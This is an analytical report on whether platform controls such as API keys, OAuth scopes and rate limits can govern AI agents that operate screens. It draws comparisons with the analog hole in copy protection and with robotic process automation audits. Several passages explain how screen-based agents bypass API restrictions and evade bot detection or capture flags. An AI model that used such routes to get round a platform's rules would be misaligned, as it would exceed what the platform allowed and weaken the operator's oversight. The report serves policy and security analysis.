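# Can platform controls govern AI agents that act through screens and keyboards?

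## How access rules work for APIs, and what changes when an agent uses the screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software roughly as a person would, by reading the screen or page and sending clicks, taps and keystrokes. In 2024 Anthropic opened a beta programme for such an agent, in February 2026 Perplexity built one that operates a virtual computer, and in September 2026 OpenAI made computer use a headline feature of its model GPT-6 Astra, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

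Platforms (the operators of websites, apps and operating systems) usually set their rules for programs at the API (application programming interface). Programs use this channel to request data or actions in a fixed format, usually with a key that identifies the caller. An agent that uses the screen can skip the API. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, says this makes Astra attractive to businesses, because nobody has to build an API integration for each application. Skipping the API also puts in doubt the platform's rules on how many requests a program may make, what it may do, and whether it must identify itself.

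Ordering a kettle from an online shop is enough to show the difference.

### Ordering by API

The developer of a shopping program must first register it. In Salesforce's software for online shops, an administrator creates an entry for the program, lists what the program may do, and copies a client ID and a secret, which the system displays only once, according to Salesforce's *Checkout Session Authentication*. The ID and secret serve as an API key. Later requests include them, or something derived from them, so the shop can identify the program.

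The program now has an identity but no authority over anyone's account. Shops can grant that authority through OAuth, a standard that Hardt (2012) set out in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a specification for shopping through software intermediaries, applies OAuth to orders like this one. UCP's *Identity Linking Capability* describes the steps. The program sends the customer to the shop's own login page, where the customer signs in and consents. The shop returns a code, which the program exchanges for an access token. From then on, the program presents the token and never handles the password.

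Hardt defines an access token as a string "denoting a specific scope, lifetime, and other access attributes". A scope is a named permission. UCP uses one scope for reading orders and another for managing them. It forbids the program from requesting more scopes than the shop's published settings call for. Some scopes are broad. For example, Google's *Identity linking*, a guide for merchants, prescribes scopes that cover every checkout operation at once.

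Other companies divide access more finely. Under the rules in Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, an anonymous agent may search the catalogue and fill a cart, but it cannot open a checkout. An agent that signs its requests cryptographically may open a checkout but cannot complete the purchase. To do that, an agent needs a token with a specific permission to complete purchases. Looking up orders afterwards requires another permission, and the agent can retrieve only orders placed through it.

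The shop also sets rate limits, which cap how many requests or actions one key, account or address may make in a given time. Shopify's default for its global product catalogue is five requests a second for each API client, and a program that exceeds its allowance at a shop receives error 429 with a number of seconds to wait. Walmart's *Rate limiting*, which covers programs that work on behalf of sellers, describes a common mechanism in which a bucket refills at a fixed rate, each call removes one unit, and the server refuses calls while the bucket is empty. Walmart keeps one allowance for each approved app and another for the seller's own direct calls, so a busy app cannot use up the seller's share.

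Because the token comes with every request, the shop can check each one and log it under the program's name. UCP requires shops to verify the token's issuer, expiry, scopes and client on every request. Shopify also requires the buyer's IP address with calls that carry a token, so a scheduled job that runs with no buyer present fails because it has no address to send. If the program misbehaves, the shop or the customer can revoke its access without affecting the customer's password or other apps. Under UCP, revoking the refresh token, which the program uses to obtain new access tokens, immediately invalidates every access token issued from it.

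### Ordering by screen

Suppose the customer instead asks a computer-use agent to buy the kettle in a browser already logged in to the shop. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the agent's loop. The developer's software sends the task to the model, which returns one or more actions. The software carries them out in order, captures the updated screen and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model returns no further action. An action can be just a left click at a pair of screen coordinates, such as 640 across and 60 down in a sample from Anthropic's *Computer use tool*.

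The click reaches the software as an input event, the signal it gets when someone uses a key, mouse or touchscreen, or when a program imitates that use. The method of imitation differs by system. The benchmark in *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) turns the same click command into an event from a Python automation library on Linux, a runtime call on Windows or macOS, a tap sent through Android's debugging tool, or an action in Apple's app-testing framework on iOS. None of these methods needs the shop's cooperation.

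Agents also differ in what they read. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts browsing agents into those that parse the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of page elements; those that rely on annotated screenshots; and those that do both. Outside the browser, the nearest equivalent to the DOM is the accessibility tree, a structured description of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers for blind users also rely on. Shen and colleagues ran their main tests on screenshots alone, because every system can supply a screenshot while accessibility data can be incomplete or missing.

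What a shop can do about an agent depends on whether the agent reads the DOM or screenshots. Scrambling the structure of the shop's pages hampers an agent that reads the DOM, though it may also hamper blind customers' screen readers. An agent that reads screenshots needs only the image of the page that sighted customers need, so the shop cannot withhold it without losing their business.

Where the agent runs matters at least as much. A cloud agent acts in a browser or virtual computer run by its provider, so its traffic reaches the shop from the provider's addresses, which the shop can recognise or block once it knows them. A local agent acts in the user's own browser or on the user's own device. The Claude for Chrome extension and the ChatGPT Atlas browser work this way. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a version that opens apps, clicks and types on the user's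 Mac. A local agent's traffic can come from an ordinary home connection. Many agents also run in browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and send the same generic browser description as millions of people. Wang and colleagues conclude that the address and the browser description cannot distinguish such agents from humans.

### What the shop loses

When an agent uses a customer's browser, the shop receives the requests under the customer's login, with nothing that separately identifies the agent. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that logging in proves control of an account, and that automated programs can use valid credentials too. The order log will show that the customer bought a kettle, whether the customer or an agent placed the order.

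In Xu and Li's survey of access routes, a browser exposes more kinds of signal than a plain API client does. But a person in a browser, a scripted browser and a computer-use tool all expose the same kinds, so the shop has to infer whether a visitor is automated, which an API key would have settled. Bot detection makes this inference from traffic, browser features or behaviour.

The loss of scopes is probably the more serious one for the customer. During a user session, a service treats whoever holds the login as the account's owner, so the agent can do anything the customer can, such as change the delivery address, pay with a saved card, read years of past orders or close the account. If the customer asked for a kettle, only the agent's instructions and any safeguards its provider has added limit it to that task. The shop has no list of permitted actions to check the agent's actions against.

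OAuth was a response to almost the same arrangement. People used to give third-party programs their passwords, and Hardt lists the problems this caused. The programs stored the passwords, often in plain text. They gained overly broad access, and the owner could not limit how long it lasted or which parts of the account it covered. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others. Computer-use agents bring back many of these problems, but a local agent in an open session does not need to hold the password, and the customer can stop it by closing the browser. The shop, however, cannot revoke the agent's access alone. It can end the session or suspend the account, but either measure also affects the customer.

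Walmart gives each app its own API usage allowance. But a website that cannot recognise an agent has to count activity by account, IP address or browser, so it adds the agent's activity to the customer's. If the agent exceeds a limit, the website blocks the customer.

### What the shop keeps, and who else can enforce a rule

Much of the shop's control never depended on the API. Its server stores the price and the stock count, so an agent using the screen can't buy a kettle that the server lists as sold out. A limit of two kettles per account also applies whether a person or an agent is buying.

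Confirmation steps still work when an agent uses the screen, but less reliably. A one-time code sent by email is evidence of the customer's consent only if the agent cannot open the mailbox, and an agent on the customer's own computer often can. Device checks use attestation, a cryptographic statement by a device or provider about what hardware, software or organisation is behind a request. These checks can detect a fake or modified device, but an agent on the customer's own unmodified laptop may pass because the laptop is genuine. The shop can also forbid automation in its terms of use and sue over breaches, although courts have not settled who "accesses" a site when an agent does the clicking.

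Other parties can see things that the shop cannot.

| Layer | What it can observe | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Website operator | Requests, network address, browser features, mouse and typing behaviour on its own pages, account history | A request, an address, a session or an account; it can also demand a test or a confirmation |
| App maker | Activity inside the app, plus the device information that the operating system exposes | Login, payment or the whole app on a device that fails its checks |
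| Operating-system maker | Which programs record the screen, read the accessibility tree or send input events | Those abilities, by refusing or withdrawing a permission |
| Agent's provider | The user's instruction, the screenshots or page contents, every action the model proposes | A task, a site, a single action or a user |

The provider has the fullest view, since only the provider has both the instruction and the action. Google's *Computer use* describes one control at this layer. The model's response can include a safety decision that classes the proposed action as allowed, as needing the user's confirmation, or as blocked. But the developer's code carries out the action, so a confirmation step works only if that code enforces it. The provider's customer is the user, not the shop, so the provider has good reason to stop an agent from emptying a bank account by mistake, and much less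 reason to enforce a shop's objection to automated price comparison. An open-source agent may have no provider if the user runs it with a model on their own hardware.

### How capable the agents are

This matters mainly if agents can complete a checkout, and in 2024 they often failed at far simpler tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a live Linux desktop, the best model initially scored 12.24%, compared with 72.36% for people. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that by July 2026 leading agents exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

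OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that the benchmark has two scores: the share of tasks an agent completes in full, and the average share of checkpoints it passes. These can differ widely. *Desktop-Delta Bench* gives 20.6% and 54.8%, respectively, for the best configuration at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% in September, but that figure is comparable with only one of the two earlier scores, so it can't safely be read as a leap from 20.6%. Completion time is easier to interpret. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task, less than half the human median.

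Agents still perform unevenly across operating systems. In tests that Shen and colleagues published in November 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. Three leading models beat the human rate on Linux. The best result was 54.2% on macOS and 41.7% on iOS, the latter 33.5 points below people. An agent that works well on a shop's website may therefore still do poorly in the same shop's iPhone app.

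These scores are also limited as evidence about access controls because they measure whether an agent can do a task when nobody is trying to stop it. *OS-Omni* uses custom applications, including a mock shop and a mock bank, for 180 of its 300 tasks so that the tests don't depend on live services or real accounts.

Forlini wrote in September that agents that operate the screen were still not a mainstream part of computer work for most people, but the products are easy to get. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, and all of them completed a flight booking, a shopping task and a forum post on a test website. The seven were ChatGPT Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet browser, Meta's Manus and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it advertises as better at computer use across its workplace product,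 its coding tool and its API (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

### Three controls and two views of them

Three of the controls in the kettle example weaken most when the agent moves to the screen. Rate limits no longer have a separate caller to count. Permissions, which let a program do a named thing such as read a calendar, record the screen or send input events, no longer match the boundaries of the task. Agent disclosure, in which an agent or its provider tells a platform or a person that software is acting, came with the API key but is optional on the screen. Wang and colleagues call the existing schemes for self-identification "fundamentally voluntary" because malicious operators can stay silent and even benign ones do not identify themselves consistently.

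On one reading, screen access makes API rules optional. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) calls the agents' approach "service-agnostic", because they work only through the rendered interface and need no integration with the service. If so, a platform that offers something to people also offers it to programs, regardless of its API terms. Under Shopify's tiers, for example, an agent with no credentials cannot open a checkout through the API, but it can click the checkout button in a customer's logged-in browser. Stricter API rules would then mostly burden the developers who were willing to register, and give the rest another reason to use the screen.

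The rival view is that enforcement only moves to another layer. An agent still needs a device, an operating system that lets it read the screen and click, an account in good standing and usually an identifiable provider with a legal address, and someone can block the agent at each of these points. On this view, the API was just the easiest place to enforce a rule, and platforms will now put more effort into enforcing it elsewhere.

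The two views agree about the mechanics but disagree about whether anyone at the other layers has enough information to tell an agent from its user, a reason to act on it, and a way to act without also locking out the user. A shop that depends on Apple, Google or Microsoft to restrain an agent also gives up control of the rule, because those companies will restrain agents in ways that suit them, and all three have AI products of their own.

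## The analog hole in copy protection

Film studios faced the same gap long before AI agents existed. A studio can encrypt a film on a disc or on its way to a subscriber, but the film must end up as a picture and sound that a person can perceive. A camera and a microphone can then record it. Engineers and lawyers call this gap the analog hole.

The term also has a narrower meaning, which Dan Glickman, then head of the Motion Picture Association of America, explained to a House subcommittee in November 2005. Films increasingly reached homes in encrypted digital form, but most American televisions accepted only an analogue signal. Converting the film for those televisions removed the protection, and a second device could then turn the signal back into an unprotected digital file. In his testimony, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Content Protection in the Digital Age* (2006), Glickman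 said that this took only general-purpose home equipment and required no act of circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. He was asking for a new law, so he had a reason to stress the DMCA's limits.

### Attempts to close it

The Macrovision Corporation developed an early countermeasure that added pulses to the analogue signal leaving a video player. Televisions still showed the picture normally, but in a video recorder the pulses upset the automatic gain control, a circuit that adjusts the strength of the incoming signal, and the copy came out garbled. The method worked only if the recorder reacted to the pulses, so the studios depended on recorder manufacturers, which had no particular reason to help them.

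Congress made the reaction compulsory through the DMCA, which added section 1201(k) to Title 17 of the U.S. Code. After an 18-month grace period, nobody could sell a new VHS recorder in the United States unless it either refused to record a protected signal or made a recording that was visibly degraded on playback. Makers of recorders in the rival Beta format had to comply only once Americans were buying 1,000 of them a year.

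The subsection also restricted the studios, which could use the technology on prerecorded tapes and pay-per-view films but not to stop viewers from recording ordinary broadcasts. Professional and second-hand recorders were exempt, as were signals that a camcorder received through its lens. A person could therefore still buy a camcorder and film the television. Elsewhere in section 1201, Congress declined to impose a general duty on electronics makers to design products that respond to protection measures.

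Digital connections use a different method, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed to encrypt video between the player and the display. The player sends a protected film only after the display shows that it holds valid secret keys, which manufacturers get by signing a licence that limits what their products may do with the film. In 2010 somebody published the master key from which the device keys derive, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. HDCP stayed in use because the licence and the DMCA still constrain companies that sell equipment openly. But even an unbroken HDCP protects the video only until it reaches the display, which has to decrypt the picture to show it.

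The *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005* was an attempt to deal with the remaining analogue sockets. Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced it in the House in December 2005. The bill would have required devices that digitise analogue video to detect and obey two signals, CGMS-A, which carried copying instructions alongside the picture, and VEIL, a mark hidden in the picture's brightness. Anyone who used VEIL would eventually have had to use CGMS-A too, so finding VEIL alone would have suggested that somebody had removed the instructions. Sellers of non-compliant devices would have risked damages of $200 to $2,500 per device, and up to five years in prison for a wilful first offence committed for profit.

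The computer scientist Ed Felten tried to find out what the bill would require. In *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he says the company that sold VEIL offered him the specification if he paid $10,000 and promised not to discuss it. The specification covered only the detector, not the technology that inserts the mark.

At the 2005 hearing, Gigi Sohn of the advocacy group Public Knowledge had objected that a draft of the bill would remove a safety valve for fair use, the copying that copyright law permits without the owner's consent. She said the industry itself had described the analog hole that way when defending the DMCA. The bill went to a subcommittee in 2006 and no further. It would not have covered the camera anyway, because it applied only to devices designed to take in a video signal or read a recording.

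Glickman conceded that committed pirates would break any measure, and said the studios wanted to discourage "casual misuse" by otherwise law-abiding people. By that standard, a control can be useful even if experts get around it.

### The Darknet argument

That standard assumes that the experts cannot supply everybody else. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued that they could. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copied files, from floppy disks passed between friends to peer-to-peer networks. They made three assumptions:

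- Some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
- Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
- Fast connections link the users to one another.

If all three hold, a protection system has to be perfect, because a single unprotected copy can reach everyone who wants it. Felten called this "break once, infringe anywhere" in *DarkNet* (2002), also from Princeton's CITP.

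Methods for breaking copy protection spread the same way films do. Biddle and colleagues called a system weak if what people learned by breaking one player let them break the others, and gave DVD encryption as their example. Code for removing that encryption appeared on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts, despite the DMCA.

Biddle and colleagues were harshest about laws that would make devices look for hidden marks, as the 2005 bill later proposed. They argued that few people would choose a device that obeys such marks, because one that ignores them is more useful. Simple changes to a file could destroy the mark. Most schemes also put the same secret key in every detector, and somebody would eventually extract it. Hardware detectors would be useless within days, although their owners expected to keep them for years. They thought such schemes were "doomed to failure". Congress did not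 pass the 2005 bill, so it never tested that forecast.

The assumptions held up well. In a review of 2008, EFF, a group that campaigns against digital rights management (DRM, the general name for these controls), reported that people were still getting around copy protection and that online music had gone DRM-free. EFF was not neutral, but the music sellers' decision to drop DRM is good evidence because they had wanted it to work. Ten years after the paper, Ars Technica called its predictions "impressively accurate" in an article quoted in WLUG's *How Four Microsoft Engineers Proved That The "Darknet" Would Defeat DRM*.

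The business forecast was less accurate. Biddle and colleagues expected that sellers would probably earn more from unprotected files than from protected ones and would have to compete with the darknet on convenience and price. Sellers of music downloads did drop copy protection. Film and television streaming services compete on convenience but still encrypt what they send, and many people pay for them even though unprotected copies circulate. The paper contained a hint of this outcome, describing DVDs as a success beyond the industry's wildest expectations although their encryption was already broken.

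The argument was also narrower than people often assume. Biddle and colleagues considered works distributed to thousands or millions of people, and expressly excluded personal, industrial and military secrets. They also thought it was easier to tie a program to one licensed machine than to protect a film, because film protection must hide secret keys as well as resist tampering. But they noted that attackers had broken every software protection scheme deployed up to then.

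### Apps that blank themselves in screenshots

The Darknet argument left out secrets such as private messages, which some apps now protect with a method borrowed from film copy protection. On Android, an app can mark a window as secure to keep it out of screenshots. Windows has offered something similar since Windows 7. The Desktop Window Manager, which combines all open windows into one picture, sends the marked window to the monitor but leaves it out of the copy it gives to capture tools. Depending on the setting, a screenshot shows a black rectangle or no window at all.

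Microsoft's developer blog described the flag as "just an obstacle, not a security measure" in *How do I make it more difficult for somebody to take a screenshot ...?* (2013). Microsoft's reference page, *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)*, offers "no guarantee" of protection and gives the example of somebody photographing the screen.

*The DRM Flag That Isn't DRM*, by the security firm IOActive, similarly concludes that the flag stops ordinary screenshots and screen sharing but not a camera or a user willing to run code against the app on their own machine. Premium streaming services use a stronger method, in which secure hardware decrypts the film and never passes the picture to the operating system. This prevents software on the machine from capturing the picture, but a phone camera can still record the screen.

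Microsoft's *Screen capture protection* suggests tracing leaks from photographs of the screen, for which administrators of remote desktops can display a QR code that identifies the session. Biddle and colleagues had considered a similar measure for films, a hidden mark identifying the buyer. They saw fewer technical problems with it than with marks that every device must obey, but doubted that it would be easy to use as evidence in court.

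The best-known use of the Windows flag was against Microsoft's own Recall feature. Recall, announced in May 2024, takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the screenshots in a searchable database on the user's computer. Microsoft withdrew it after an outcry over security and later brought it back with changes. On 21 May 2025 the messaging service Signal responded by setting the flag by default in its Windows 11 app. The flag was meant for films, but it was the best tool available. Writing for Signal in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) explained that Microsoft had given app developers no specific way to keep their content out of Recall, although it excluded private browser windows by default.

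With the flag on, screen readers and magnifiers used by blind and partially sighted people may not work properly, as jlund acknowledged. Signal therefore lets users turn it off after a warning and a confirmation. The setting affects only the user's own computer, so the person at the other end of a chat can still take screenshots. Besides Recall, jlund discussed AI agents with broad permissions, and asked operating system makers to let apps deny these agents access to sensitive content.

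Little has changed for app developers since then. Signal's *Screen Security*, a help page, still lists the block as the default on Windows 11. The controls Microsoft has added are mostly for people other than developers. Recall has a filter, on by default, that helps keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of its database, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that organisations could write policies to keep sensitive content out of Recall's screenshots, though this option is off until an administrator sets it up. Neither control is what Signal asked for. IOActive still regards the flag as a reasonable workaround on consumer machines, where an app has no other way to opt out.

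### Copying a film and placing an order

The analogy fits computer-use agents closely when they read the screen, because an online shop cannot hide from them what it shows its customers. The shop cannot use the Windows flag, because a program may set it only on its own windows, and a web page appears in the browser's window. The maker of a desktop app can set the flag, and an agent that relies on ordinary screenshots will then see a blank. But the flag suits cases like Recall, in which the user and the app want to keep out the same third party. A customer who has asked an agent for help wants it to see the screen, and can turn the flag off if the app allows it, as Signal does.

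Acting through a screen differs from copying what it shows, because a live service has to carry out the action. Once somebody has copied a film, the copy plays without the studio's help, and the studio can't recall it. An agent that clicks "Buy" has only sent a request. The shop can decline it, require a human-verification test, hold the order for review or cancel it before dispatch. A messaging service can refuse to deliver a message, and a bank can delay a payment until the customer confirms it.

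The "break once" argument is considerably weaker for agents, because one leaked film can supply everybody, while an agent that gets past a shop's check has placed only one order and must pass the check again for the next. The technique may still spread, as the DVD code did, but the shop can change its check overnight on its own server. A law on hidden marks would have left outdated detectors in people's homes for years.

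The line between reading and acting is slightly blurred. Reading a website also requires a live server, so a shop can slow down or cut off an agent that requests thousands of product pages, though it cannot take back the pages already read. Some actions are also hard to undo. A recipient cannot unread a message, and money sent by instant transfer may be gone before anyone looks at the payment. To control such actions, the server has to identify the agent's request and refuse or delay it before accepting it.

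Refusing agents also makes a platform less useful to customers who rely on them. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that a locked song is worth less to a buyer than an unlocked copy. A shop that turns agents away may likewise lose the sale to a rival that accepts them. A bank risks less, because moving an account is more trouble than buying from a different shop.

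## Robotic process automation in companies

Companies used software to operate other programs through their screens years before language models could do it, and they seldom had reason to hide it. This practice is called robotic process automation (RPA), and its "robots", or bots, are programs. The German software company SAP describes RPA as software that can "do basic tasks across multiple applications, just as human workers do". Some bots also call APIs, but a bot can use a company's existing software without anyone having to change it, as *ProAgent* (2023) points out. For example, a company may rely on a thirty-year-old accounting program that has no API and whose maker no longer exists. Paying someone to build an API could cost more than the typing it would save, so the company has a bot use the same window as its clerks.

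### An invoice bot at work

Suppose a company receives 300 supplier invoices a day as PDF files, and a bot types them into the accounting program. At 6 p.m. a central scheduler starts the bot on a virtual Windows computer and gives it a queue of invoices. The bot signs in to Windows under its own account. It fetches the accounting program's password from a credential vault, which is an encrypted store that releases passwords only to approved accounts. The bot types the password into the login window. The password does not appear in the bot's script, so the developer does not need to know it.

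A text-recognition tool extracts the supplier, date and amount from each invoice, and the bot must find the right box for each. Its developer has usually recorded a selector, a short description of a screen element, such as "the text box named GrossAmount in the window titled New Invoice". The bot searches the accessibility tree (or the DOM, on a web page) for a matching element and types the amount there. Some programs expose no such structure, especially over a remote desktop, which sends only a picture of the window. The bot then looks for a stored image of the label or clicks at fixed coordinates. After clicking Save, it copies the new document number from the screen into a log.

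If an invoice cites a purchase order that doesn't exist, the bot sets it aside for a clerk and moves on to the next, because trying again would not help. If the invoice window fails to open, the fault may be temporary, so the bot saves a screenshot, restarts the program and tries again a few times before alerting somebody. The developer has to foresee all of these cases, which is why *ProAgent* describes RPA as poor at complex tasks that require decisions along the way.

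If an update to the accounting program renames the amount box, the selector finds nothing and every remaining invoice fails, but somebody will notice. With a vaguer selector, the bot may instead type the gross amount into a new box meant for the net amount and record the entry as successful. On the web, where layouts change often, bots need frequent reconfiguration, according to *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026). Software makers have therefore always been able to disable bots by redesigning a screen, and they have often done so by accident.

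### Attended and unattended bots

The invoice bot is unattended, meaning it runs on its own machine with nobody watching. An attended bot runs on an employee's computer, in their session, when they start it. A call-centre worker might use one to copy a caller's new address into four systems. Those systems record the change under the worker's name, just as a shop records a local agent's purchase under the user's name.

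Companies could accept an attended bot's access because a worker was there to notice mistakes. A local agent in a customer's browser has the same access, but the customer may leave it unattended for half an hour.

### Accounts, vaults and logs

For unattended bots, companies mostly adapted the controls they already used for staff. When each bot has its own account, the logs show which bot did what, and an administrator can disable a bot without locking out a clerk. The vault can change the bots' passwords regularly, and the scheduler lets the company see and stop all its bots from one place. Companies also applied segregation of duties, the accounting rule that whoever enters an invoice may not approve its payment. A bot with both a clerk's and a manager's rights would defeat that rule.

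Some applications have a setting that enables automation. UiPath, a large RPA vendor, says its bots can work SAP's Java desktop program only if scripting is enabled on both the local machine and the server. The server's administrators, who often work for the same company as the bot's owners, can leave scripting off. A bot that works only from the screen image doesn't need scripting, but it is less reliable.

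The US government requires its own agencies to follow part of this practice. Memorandum M-19-17 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (May 2019), requires agencies to manage the digital identities of automated technologies, including RPA tools and AI, so that each identity is "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". Agencies must also have ways to issue, update, revoke and destroy the credentials. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) still cites it as current policy.

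Agencies found the rule awkward to apply because their identity systems were designed for people. Some forms had a field for the location of a bot's desk. Some agencies ran bots on shared group accounts, which made the bots harder to tell from other software. The General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, helped write the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2021), which offers non-binding advice. It recommends that each bot have a sponsor, who answers for it, and a custodian, who runs it from day to day. If the staff directory requires a first and last name, a finance bot can be named "CFO DW12", where DW stands for digital worker.

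The playbook also scores the harm a bot could do. The scoring system covers tools with some AI or decision-making ability, so it would apply to the invoice bot if the bot used a model to read the PDFs. Running unattended would add 10 points, ordinary agency data 5, access to the internal network 5, routine internal output 5, and a standard account 10. The total would be 35, the highest score in the "low" band, where an agency may decide that the bot needs no identity of its own. If the invoices contained personal data, the score would rise to 85, or "high", and the bot would need phishing-resistant credentials, such as hardware keys. Letting the bot act on its own conclusions without human review adds only 10 points. The score depends far more on what a bot can reach than on how freely it acts, which made sense for scripts but may understate the risk from agents that choose their own steps.

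### What auditors found at GSA

GSA should have been good at this, because it helped with the playbook and founded a government-wide RPA community with more than 1,400 members. Its inspector general has audited its bots twice.

The first audit, in November 2023, examined GSA's reported savings of over 240,000 working hours a year from more than 70 bots. The auditors found that GSA had not checked the hours with the bots' users or tracked what the bots cost. GSA acknowledged the audit's recommendations, and GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that the agency had since acted on them.

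Security was the subject of GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024). In December 2022 GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. Its own policy required three kinds of monitoring, and it had carried out none of them:

- GSA never built the automatic check that would have flagged a bot reading or moving more data than it should.
- The custodians were supposed to review the bots' logs every week, but nobody had given them access to the logs.
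- Nobody completed the annual review that was meant to approve each bot for further use.

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a revised policy without the three checks.

The auditors also read the security plans of 16 systems that bots used. None described the bots' access as the policy required, and seven did not mention bots. GSA had introduced the requirement in November 2019, according to the version history in its *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023). When GSA learned of the gaps, it downgraded the requirement to "suggested actions". The auditors had chosen the 16 systems by judgement, so the result does not extend to all 21 systems that bots used, but at most five of the 21 could have met the requirement.

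GSA did not promptly remove people's access when it retired bots. Its policy allowed 14 days to report accounts that were no longer needed, but 55 of the 56 custodians of retired bots kept their access for longer. For almost ten months, seven of them kept access to a bot that had handled personal data such as social security numbers. None of the bots' 13 developers had lost access. The programme's director said nobody had considered how to retire a bot when setting up the programme.

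GSA agreed with all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It said its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. GSA OIG replied that it had described this danger as background on RPA in general, not as a finding about GSA. GSA also said its policy changes kept the bots secure, though it promised to restore the requirement on security plans. In April 2026, GSA OIG's entry on Oversight.gov still listed four of the seven recommendations as open.

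The auditors did not report a breach or any damage by a bot. The case still casts doubt on whether an organisation's control is enough to make bots safe, because GSA owned the logs and could have read them at any time.

### What software vendors charge for and forbid

Software vendors and employers have different interests in bots. Many vendors charge per user, so a bot that does ten clerks' work through one login could reduce the vendor's sales from ten licences to one. Vendors responded by selling licences for bots, such as Microsoft's "unattended" licence for bots that run its Office programs.

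SAP went to court over a related problem, indirect use, in which people or programs use its software through other software. The drinks company Diageo had two applications, Gen2 and Connect, that exchanged data with its SAP system. In 2017 the High Court in London held that Diageo needed SAP licences for the people who used those applications. The law firm Pillsbury cites access by RPA bots as another example of indirect use.

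SAP's contracts also cover bots that never use an API. In its standard terms, SAP (2022) defines "use" to include displaying information the software produces, so a bot that only reads the screen counts as using it. Licensing slides from SAP (2020) list bots alongside humans and devices as users of the core system. SAP now offers to charge by the number of documents, such as sales orders, that outside programs create. Counting these documents can be contentious. In one case described in an SAP support note, a customer's SAP-built bots triggered such counts through an API, although SAP's guide had suggested the bots needed no extra licence.

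AI agents prompted SAP to publish a stricter rule in April 2026, though it covers only APIs. The policy prohibits customers from using SAP's APIs with autonomous or generative AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through routes that SAP endorses (SAP, 2026). SAP may slow, suspend or end access for customers who break the policy. ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) reports that an SAP architect told a June webinar that agents short of context often proceed by trial and error, which multiplies their calls. SAP had already slowed some customers' traffic to protect others.

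Enforcement has been milder than the policy's wording. By July SAP had blocked only one interface, which customers used to extract data in bulk, and they could postpone the block until the end of 2026. In slides explaining the policy, SAP (2026) promised dialogue before restrictions and said customers could use any company's AI through endorsed routes. One of these is a gateway where each agent gets its own limited credentials and leaves its own audit trail, much like an unattended bot with its own account.

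Some customers were not reassured. DSAG, the German-speaking user group, warned in *New SAP API Policy* that the policy could make planning and innovation harder. The trade publication Techzine contrasted SAP with Salesforce and ServiceNow, and reported that SAP's chief customer officer said outside agents must go through SAP's own assistant, Joule. That position is narrower than the one in the slides. *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (Tredger, 2026) reports that by late October SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, was promising "full interoperability" through a separate agent gateway.

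The policy covers programming interfaces, extensions and "related data transmission interfaces" but does not mention screens, so an agent that opens SAP in a browser under an employee's login seems to fall outside it. SAP could answer that its web pages call programming interfaces in the background, and that the policy forbids getting around its controls by "impersonation techniques". That argument would be awkward for SAP because it sells screen automation itself. SAP's *Workflow orchestration* advertises a tool that operates old systems and web pages through the user interface when no API is available.

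### Adding models to the bots

RPA vendors now also sell computer-use agents. Microsoft added computer use to Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, in 2025, and UiPath has a similar product called ScreenPlay. Other additions are more modest. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes established automation platforms with new building blocks that call a language model for tasks such as drafting a reply to a customer or sending a message to the right employee, while the rest of the workflow stays the same.

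The main advantage of a model over a script is that it may keep working when the screen changes. *SmartFlow* (Jain, Paliwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that recognises the visible parts of a screen, turns them into text and uses a language model to work out the steps. It was designed to handle new layouts without anyone rewriting a script. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* also cites research in which agents adapted better than scripts to changing interfaces, but warns that agents may cost more to run, especially on large workloads. A company that processes 300 invoices a day through a stable screen may well keep its script.

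The controls used for scripted automation still apply to AI agents. An administrator can give an agent its own account and keep the password in a vault, and Copilot Studio lets the builder restrict the agent to listed websites and programs. Reviewing an agent in advance is harder than reviewing a script, because the model chooses its steps as it goes. An auditor can read a script and see that it never opens the payments screen, but has to rely on the account's permissions to keep an agent out.

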